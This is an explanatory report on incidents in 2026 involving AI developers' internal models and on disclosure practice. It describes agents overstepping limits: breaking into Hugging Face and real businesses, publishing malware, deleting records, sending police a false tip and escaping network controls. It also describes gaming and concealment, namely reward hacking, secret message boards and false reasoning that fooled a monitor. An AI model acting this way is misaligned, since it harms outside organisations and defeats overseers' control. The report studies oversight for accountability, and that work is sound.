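OpenAI replayed earlier sessions with the new safeguards, which missed only cases that it considered minor. In one, the model tried to connect to other employees' machines for no good reason. OpenAI reported no serious evasion in the several weeks since it had restored access. It published this on 20 July, the day its investigators linked one of its internal research models to the break-in at Hugging Face. The break-in doesn't contradict OpenAI's report, because it came from evaluations, which had weaker monitoring than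 staff use.

### The contractors' missing filters

Anthropic's filter gap affected about 50,000 contractors whom outside vendors had hired and vetted. They generated around 133 million exchanges while rating and testing models. According to The Next Web, a setting meant only for internal use had turned off logging and the blocking of dangerous biological requests. Anthropic admitted that before April 2026 an attacker could probably have got a job with one of the vendors.

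To find out whether anyone had misused the gap, Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 5 to screen every message people had sent. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and all but 62 of the other 440 came from deliberate safety testing. Staff read those 62 and found no clear misuse. This is fairly strong evidence that no disaster occurred, although it depends on Sonnet 5 having flagged the dangerous requests. Anthropic concluded that it was now more likely to have other, similar problems it did not know about.

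The contractors who took an access key worked on the same platforms. Their route stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of those weeks they could reach Mythos Preview, again without biological filters. Anthropic cut them off within 90 minutes of learning about the access. The Next Web does not connect the two problems, but both ended in April 2026, so the tip about the key may have led Anthropic to the missing filters.

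### The Hugging Face intrusion

An internal-only OpenAI research model, used by a small number of staff, was mainly responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI had trained the model to be persistent and to work with other agents. In July 2026 it was taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, when some of its agents looked for answers outside the test. GPT-5.6 Sol, a model sold to customers, also took part.

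OpenAI had several earlier warnings, as its technical report and *OpenAI's The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) show:

- **12 May:** during training, an agent left a note for other agents on an internal service that was meant only for supplying software. Others replied, and the service became a message board.
- **26 May:** agents reached the internet without permission. Around this time an internal team saw both the messages and the internet access.
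- **27 June:** a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run that was using the message board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it.
- **5 July:** OpenAI took the service offline after the agents' activity had crashed it. Testing resumed two days later.
- **8 July:** agents got back onto the internet.
- **11 to 13 July:** agents broke into Hugging Face.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face announced the break-in.
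- **19 to 21 July:** an alert about OpenAI's own systems led investigators to the agents. They made the connection with Hugging Face on 20 July, and OpenAI announced it the next day.

The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private collections of code. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) had already identified the intruder as an autonomous system of AI agents, but had not identified whose it was. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe.

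Poor communication was as much to blame as poor detection. The leaders who handled the outage in early July did not understand the significance of the message board, although an internal team had seen it in May. OpenAI monitored its models' written reasoning for signs of trouble during much of its training and most staff use of coding agents, but not during the tests involved. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be generous, because OpenAI improved the monitors using what it learned from the incident.

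The test's design made matters worse. ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the break-in. Many agents already had the answer they needed but wrongly believed the grader would also check how they had found it, and they kept attacking Hugging Face for days with no effect on their scores. A few agents recognised that the activity was wrong and refused to join in.

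OpenAI's agents had also used a German wiki to exchange messages. The wiki's administrator was deleting their pages by 19 June, and outside researchers traced some of the traffic to OpenAI, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions*. TechRadar's *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks* reported that the company had kept the incident quiet while it dealt with Hugging Face.

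### What Anthropic found when it looked

Anthropic began checking its own hacking tests on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. By 24 July the company had found three cases in which a model had broken into real organisations. All three happened in environments built by Irregular, a security testing company. According to its instructions, Claude had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open.

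Opus 4.7 attacked a real business that had the same name as the fictional target. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed. An internal research model broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded the target was real. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations before it publicly disclosed the incidents, and neither had noticed anything.

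Anthropic first described these cases as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because the models had said they believed they were in a simulation. In a later assessment, it admitted it had relied too much on what the models said. It reran Mythos 5 from points in the original session, with clearer evidence that the internet was real. The model became more willing to acknowledge possible harm but kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now blamed biased reasoning and recklessness as well as the open connection.

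The assessment also weakened the most encouraging part of the July account, that the research model had stopped by itself. When Anthropic reran that model, it continued the attack most of the time. Opus 4.7 had also deleted records as well as taking data, and the July account had not mentioned the deletions.

The fourth case dated from January and involved an early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic's first search missed it, and staff found it in August while collecting records for an independent investigation by METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. This search was far better than the first, but Anthropic used Claude for part of it. Anthropic had also found that Mythos 5's false reasoning could persuade one of the company's new monitors that no real harm was occurring.

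### Tests run by other organisations

The UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave its agents internet access in the tests behind its findings of 4 August. Liu and Gold reported for CNN that Mythos 5 used fake identities to deceive real people and tried to plant malicious code. GPT-5.6 Sol took two unauthorised actions, one of which was registering accounts with outside services. The institute had not told the agents clearly what they could do online, and OpenAI says the institute considered this a possible contributing cause.

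Meta disclosed in the same week that one of its models in development had broken into an outside system. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), a news story on US Rep. Lieu's website, attributes the model's internet access to a mistake by an independent testing company. Days earlier, Anthropic had publicly urged other developers to check their tests, but it isn't clear whether that prompted Meta's disclosure.

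Hacking tests are a poor guide to how often models misbehave in staff use. Testers tell a model to break into something and usually run it without the protections that customers and most employees get. OpenAI found that giving its model the standard ChatGPT instructions and surrounding software could make it more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym, one such test.

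### The false tip to Philadelphia police

Anthropic's report of 9 October is harder to explain in that way. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model already on sale, was assigned to invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). It had no instruction to attack anything. One page, about an unsolved murder, had a form for tips. The model wrote that it remembered seeing someone near the scene who matched the description, although the page contained no description.

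Anthropic had told the model not to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but had not forbidden it to submit forms. The police system marked the tip as spam, so nobody investigated it. In other cases in the report, Claude models exploited flaws in outside servers or got around restrictions to reach data available only for a fee.

### Rollbacks, freezes and pauses

Some of Anthropic's responses came months before the summer's incidents. In February it noticed that Mythos Preview was writing notes to an imaginary reviewer and adding needless caveats to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic rolled the model back to a version from three days earlier, changed the training tasks and resumed training. It has not given the exact date of the rollback, which could have come before or after staff first got the model on 24 February.

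By spring the company was creating training tasks faster than it could check them. It also found that some training runs had accidentally rewarded or penalised a model's written reasoning, which could teach the model to hide what it was thinking. In April it stopped all changes to its main training environments for about a month and rebuilt the system. During the freeze it found problems in more than 10% of the environments. It also learned that staff had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

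Anthropic suspects that the remaining flaws contributed to the break-ins. To test this, it trained a model on 80 environments that it knew rewarded cheating. In simulations, this model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems. The same model before that training and several of Anthropic's public models did not behave as badly. The experiment makes a link plausible, but it used a high concentration of flawed tasks and can't establish what caused the real incidents.

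After the July discoveries, Anthropic paused hacking tests of unreleased models, both its own and those of outside testers. It soon resumed its own tests. By 31 August, most of the higher-risk training it had suspended for several weeks was running again, now with a monitor that can block an escape attempt and end the task. Some environments were still waiting for a manual check.

OpenAI stopped training and running the research model and its derivatives on 25 July, then found and shut down another version from the same family on 29 July. It announced its better-known pause on 18 August, which is often mistaken for the date the pause began. *OpenAI's Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes two weeks without reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release. OpenAI attributed the pause to the Hugging Face incident and early signs that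 its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities. Its largest planned training run was still on hold on 26 August.

OpenAI also extended monitoring to all training and evaluation in which its stronger models use tools. It aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they must pause the work. OpenAI said monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored, which is a substantial amount for a company short of chips. Fortune (2026) noted that a model's written reasoning does not always reveal its real aims, which limits the method. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki answered that the company had designed its training to reduce the chance of models learning to lie in their written reasoning.

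On 20 September, 33 days after OpenAI announced stronger network controls, a model in training got past them and reached a public chatbot. According to Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), OpenAI first stopped the affected run and later decided to pause all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. OpenAI has since dated the whole pause from 20 September to 1 October. According to the headline of TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), a kill switch also failed.

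In its safety case for that run, OpenAI had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The incident exposed a gap in the company's network restrictions. In October, OpenAI announced its rule against internet access during frontier training (Campbell 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*).

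### How long did detection and disclosure take?

| Failure | Start to discovery | Discovery to publication |
|---|---|---|
| Contractors' missing filters | About 11 months | 3½ to 4½ months |
| Early Opus 4.6 break-in | 6 to 8 months | Not established |
| Earliest of Anthropic's three July cases | About 3 to 4 months | 6 days |
| Mythos Preview gaming its rewards | Probably days | 6 to 7 months |
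| Break-in at Hugging Face | 9 days, for OpenAI | 1 day |
| False tip to police | Not established | No more than 83 days |
| OpenAI's September training incident | Not established | No more than 7 days |

The nine days for Hugging Face start on 11 July, when agents first ran commands on its servers. OpenAI's agents had first reached the internet without permission on 26 May. The public heard of the break-in 51 days after that date, and learned that OpenAI's models were involved after 56 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that Philadelphia police complained of a two-month delay over the false tip. Since 83 days passed before publication, Anthropic probably told the police some weeks before it told the public.

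The fastest disclosures came after Hugging Face had made the subject news. Anthropic did not describe the February rollback, which harmed nobody outside the company, until 31 August, at least six months later. Publicity may not fully explain the difference in speed, because a training fault takes longer to understand than a break-in.

Discovery depended even more on disclosures by others. OpenAI's alert on 19 July concerned its internal systems, and OpenAI recognised the Hugging Face break-in the next day partly because Hugging Face had announced one. OpenAI's announcement then prompted Anthropic's review, and the outside investigation that followed led Anthropic to the January case. Anthropic had the records of all four break-ins from the start, but it had been reviewing only a sample of such transcripts after the tests had finished.

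## What do developers disclose, and what do they leave out?

Anthropic and OpenAI publish far more about their internal use of AI than Google, Meta and xAI do. But none of the five is known to have said how many employees can use its unreleased models or what share of the changes to its training systems a person checks.

Both questions are on a list that Charnock and colleagues think developers should answer about the models they use for sensitive work. The list has four parts:

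- capabilities: how an internal model relates to the public ones, how it scores on tests of research skill, and what share of the company's internal computing it uses
- usage: what work the model does, how long it runs without human direction, and how people review changes to the training systems
- safeguards: what protections surround the model, how the company has tried to defeat them, and how the model does on tests of misbehaviour
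- governance: what the model may not do, who can use it, and how staff report problems

The table compares the five companies using their own documents, public statements and survey answers. A dash marks a blank entry, but the company may still have published something on the subject.

| Company | Capabilities | Usage | Safeguards | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Test scores for unreleased models, including Model 2 | Kinds of work; share of research that Claude leads | Review before staff access; monitoring; known failures | Who approved staff access to Mythos Preview; a permission it lacked |
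| OpenAI | Astra's hacking ability, before release | Kinds of work; agent-workdays per human workday | Isolation, monitoring and emergency stop; known failures | Reviews before staff use; who advises and who decides |
| Google | A contest result for an unreleased mathematics model | AlphaEvolve's work on data centres, chips and Gemini; share of code from AI | – | A risk framework that covers internal deployment |
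| Meta | An early description of Behemoth | Behemoth's role in teaching Maverick | – | A risk framework |
| xAI | – | – | Logs of staff use, kept for at least 30 days (2025) | No formal risk management requirements for internal use (2025) |

Charnock and colleagues would start with four of their questions, which they consider useful to outsiders and which take little effort to answer, in their view. What worrying behaviour does the company watch for, and how will it respond? How do its internal models differ from its public ones? What safeguards are in place? What proportion of changes to the training systems does a human expert review, and how?

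Anthropic and OpenAI have at least partly answered the first three questions. The fourth remains unanswered, which is a serious gap because Claude writes most of Anthropic's code and the company says human review has become a bottleneck. Without a figure, outsiders can't tell whether people still check the changes that shape the next model or have mostly left that to another copy of Claude.

Charnock and colleagues also considered asking how long each model had been in internal use, but gave the question lower priority. A company could therefore follow their whole list and still leave out the dates needed to work out how long its staff use a model before the public can.

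### Which disclosures does the law require?

The law requires some reporting on internal use, but the public can't read most of it.

| Channel | Required? | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Framework for managing catastrophic risk | Yes, in California | The public |
| Quarterly summaries of risk from internal use | Yes, in California, with a similar rule in New York | State officials |
| Reports of critical safety incidents | Yes, in California | State officials |
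| Model reports under the EU Code of Practice | Yes, for companies that follow the Code | EU regulators |
| Securities filings | Yes, for companies that sell shares to the public | The public |
| Anthropic's risk reports | No | The public, with some passages removed |
| Company posts about research and incidents | No | The public |

California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The EU Code sets deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on severity. By contrast, the public waited months to hear about some of the failures Anthropic disclosed in 2026. Regulators may have known about some of them sooner, but only if the incidents met the legal definitions.

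Charnock and colleagues point out that California's law and the EU Code do not specify what information about internal use developers must disclose, so two companies could comply while revealing very different amounts. They suggest that developers publish redacted versions of the quarterly summaries they already have to write, which would take little extra work. Maheshwari and colleagues have written a common standard for the reports that California, New York and the EU call for. Under this standard, developers would share most information about insider threats only with regulators.

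### Should Anthropic have discussed Mythos Preview sooner?

Anthropic's risk reports are voluntary, but its Responsible Scaling Policy commits it to publishing them. On 24 February 2026, the company published version 3.0 of the policy and a Risk Report that called Opus 4.6 its most capable model. The same day, it gave staff access to Mythos Preview, which neither document discussed. Anthropic already expected the new model to be unusually capable.

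A long report needs a cut-off date, so the omission doesn't prove that Anthropic was hiding the model. The dispute is about how soon it had to update the report. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos*, a post on the LessWrong forum, quotes two relevant rules from section 3.1 of the policy:

- If Anthropic publicly deployed a model it considered "significantly more capable" than those in the latest Risk Report, it would publish a discussion of how the model changed that report's analysis.
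- If Anthropic determined that a model in internal use was "in-scope", it would publish such a discussion within 30 days. A model was in scope if Anthropic determined that it could pose "significant risks above and beyond those posed by our public models". This included, at a minimum, any model deployed for "large-scale, fully autonomous research".

Anthropic published its discussion on 7 April, when it announced the model.

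The post argues that Anthropic probably broke the first rule. Many of the launch partners had been using Mythos Preview for several weeks by 7 April. Only chosen organisations could use the model, but in its system card Anthropic cited the rule on public deployment when explaining why it was publishing a discussion. The author reasons that if giving the model to about 40 more organisations was a public deployment, giving it to the launch partners earlier was one too.

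One commenter replied that "public deployment" naturally means that members of the public can use a model, which they still couldn't. The passage in the system card might have been left over from an older card or from a plan for a general release. This reading of "public deployment" is closer to ordinary English, but it would leave the policy with no rule for Anthropic's situation, in which some of the world's largest technology companies were using a model that the public couldn't buy.

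The author is less sure about the second rule. If Anthropic determined on 24 February that Mythos Preview was in scope, the discussion was due on 25 or 26 March, depending on whether the first day counts. Publication on 7 April met the deadline only if Anthropic made that determination on about 8 March or later, or never made it. The policy set no time limit for making the determination after staff received a model, so Anthropic could delay the deadline by deciding later.

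It is also unclear whether Mythos Preview was in scope. Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment as very low but higher than for previous models, and wrote that Mythos Preview had the potential to "significantly affect our previous risk assessment". The author asked Claude Opus 4.6, another Anthropic model, which responded that there was a strong case that Anthropic should have treated Mythos Preview as in scope. The author was not convinced, because a small increase in a very low risk may not be "significant". Staff used Mythos Preview extensively as an autonomous agent, but that isn't necessarily "large-scale, fully autonomous research".

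The post includes no reply from Anthropic. On the wording alone, the company has a reasonable defence under the second rule and a weaker one under the first, because it treated the release as covered by the first rule in its own system card. Both defences depend on gaps in a policy that Anthropic wrote. On 2 April, after the earliest possible deadline had passed, Anthropic changed the test for internal models to compare them with models covered by a previous Risk Report instead of with its public models.

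Maheshwari and colleagues recommend a risk report whenever a developer deploys a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. Under that rule, giving staff the model would have required a report, without a separate decision about scope.

The author admits the argument is in some sense nitpicking, but thinks a company that can't reliably follow its own checklist will do worse when judgements are harder. The delay also kept useful information from the public, including Anthropic's admission about the risk of the early versions.

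### What may OpenAI's staff tell outside evaluators?

Outside evaluators need access to employees as well as documents, because employees can explain what a record means and point out problems that nobody wrote down. How freely employees may speak to evaluators became a public dispute after OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, around 1 October 2026.

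OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). The company alleged a pattern of misconduct but did not disclose specifics or link the dismissals to contact with METR (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

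Korbak had been METR's technical contact during its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. He said OpenAI told him verbally, not in writing, that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR. He wrote that talking to METR was his job.

Korbak, Wang and Balesni answered in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They wrote that the investigation had no precedent and that OpenAI was developing its policies for it "in real time". They said Korbak had made every effort to follow the rules as they stood. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning readable enough to monitor. By their account, he discussed this work with board members and senior executives, checked in with his managers, and removed sensitive details before sharing material.

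Wang's case had less to do with evaluators. She said OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. The letter says that the company had given her that access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked, and that she opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes. All three denied leaking information to the press about how hard OpenAI's Astra model was to monitor.

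The public evidence isn't enough to determine who is right. The researchers have an interest in defending their conduct, but they made specific claims that OpenAI could contradict if it has records. Employers often avoid discussing individual dismissals, so OpenAI's silence on the details isn't proof of a pretext. The main disagreement about METR is whether the rules were clear at the time. If OpenAI was still writing them, Korbak could have acted in good faith and still broken a rule as the company later understood it.

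Whatever the reason for the dismissals, they could discourage other employees from talking to evaluators, since staff may be unsure what they are allowed to say. The letter asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations, and to keep its promise to let outside assessors work inside the company.

Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" on 12 September, but OpenAI's first agreements, announced on 16 November, were narrower. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the terms for Apollo Research, one of the four organisations involved. OpenAI approves a list of employees who may talk to Apollo's assessors. If anyone else approaches the assessors, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. These terms are clearer than the situation the letter described,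 but an employee with a complaint about management can't raise it privately with an assessor.

Apollo's right to publish what employees say is also limited, under terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If an engineer mentions that a monitor was off during part of a training run, for example, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, such as from logs. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. These terms protect OpenAI from rumours and misunderstandings, but they also let it keep a true statement out of Apollo's report if the only evidence is an employee's word. Apollo's right to report a refusal at least gives OpenAI a reason not to refuse often.

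Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's Slack messages. Korbak called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to withdraw quietly. Mowshowitz was glad that OpenAI had voluntarily chosen credible assessors, but agreed that their access fell short of the pledge. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list.

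EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that by early December Apollo was saying OpenAI had narrowed the four-month pilot and that Apollo might be unable to determine whether models can act against users.

### How much control do companies have over outside reports?

For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared their internal models' unedited written reasoning and private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR assessed whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running on their own without anyone's knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly start a small one, but could not make it very hard to detect or shut down.

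The companies could not veto METR's report, which was an improvement on earlier arrangements such as the one for GPT-5. But each could remove or anonymise its own private information, and METR noted a removal only if it judged the removed information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. A company could also withdraw without public notice at any point before approving the information METR would use about it. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether xAI is absent because METR didn't invite it, because it refused, or because it joined and then left.

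METR acknowledged that it depends on good relationships with the companies, so it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment. The report is good evidence about the industry in early 2026, but METR tried not to invite comparisons between companies and did not design it to show which was the most careless.

Apollo negotiated stronger terms on redaction. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask it to remove a finding merely for being unfavourable. Apollo may then explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Such explanations show readers where evidence is missing, as METR's October assessment of Anthropic did, but readers still have to trust the evaluator's judgement of evidence they can't see.

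Delaying the release of a finding is easier to justify than leaving it out. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors, published in September, give the company time to fix a problem before an assessor makes it public. Publishing a working way around a monitor before the developer has fixed the flaw would help attackers, and possibly a misaligned model. That reason for withholding the finding mostly disappears after the fix.

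### Do companies publish only what helps them?

Commercial motives explain much of what developers disclose and leave out. A developer that reports how much faster its engineers work with its model is also advertising the model. On the day OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, it announced that the model had helped create itself. Listing who can use an unreleased model doesn't help sell it, and disclosing a history of failed checks could put customers off.

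This may be why developers document productivity more than any other part of internal use. Anthropic published its staff's estimate of a fourfold productivity gain from Mythos Preview when it announced the model, but took at least six months to describe the training fault that made it roll the model back.

But Anthropic has also published facts that a company guided only by sales would have kept quiet, such as the missing biological weapons filters and Mythos Preview's attempts to hide rule-breaking. Outsiders had little chance of discovering either. Anthropic made some of these disclosures while preparing to sell shares to the public, when bad news could cost it money.

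Openness can serve a company's interests too, though this doesn't make its disclosures less useful. Anthropic presents itself as the careful developer, and admitting faults makes its other statements more believable. A company that plans to sell shares also takes a legal risk if it hides something important from investors.

Charnock and colleagues argue that developers have only weak incentives to mislead in their reports, because a written record can be used against them later. But the record deters them only if the truth eventually comes out. If Anthropic had not corrected its February Risk Report, nobody outside the company would have had the records to challenge its account of the filters.

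Developers also have legitimate reasons for secrecy. Disclosing the share of computing power a company devotes to internal models could reveal its strategy, or reveal a new training run to competitors long before release. Competitors who saw a sudden increase might also speed up their own research. Details of monitoring could help an attacker or a misaligned model avoid it. A company required to publish its failures may also search for them less thoroughly if it expects them to be embarrassing.

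Most of these problems have partial solutions. Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing general summaries, delaying the release of sensitive figures, and giving the details to regulators or evaluators under confidentiality agreements. For example, a company could report the change in the share of its computing power used internally without revealing how many chips it has.

The case for secrecy is much weaker for the two figures that none of the five companies is known to have published: the number of employees with access and the share of training changes that people review. Unlike a list of names, a rough count of employees would not tell a spy whom to target. Knowing the share of changes reviewed would help a competitor little, though a very low share would alarm regulators and customers.
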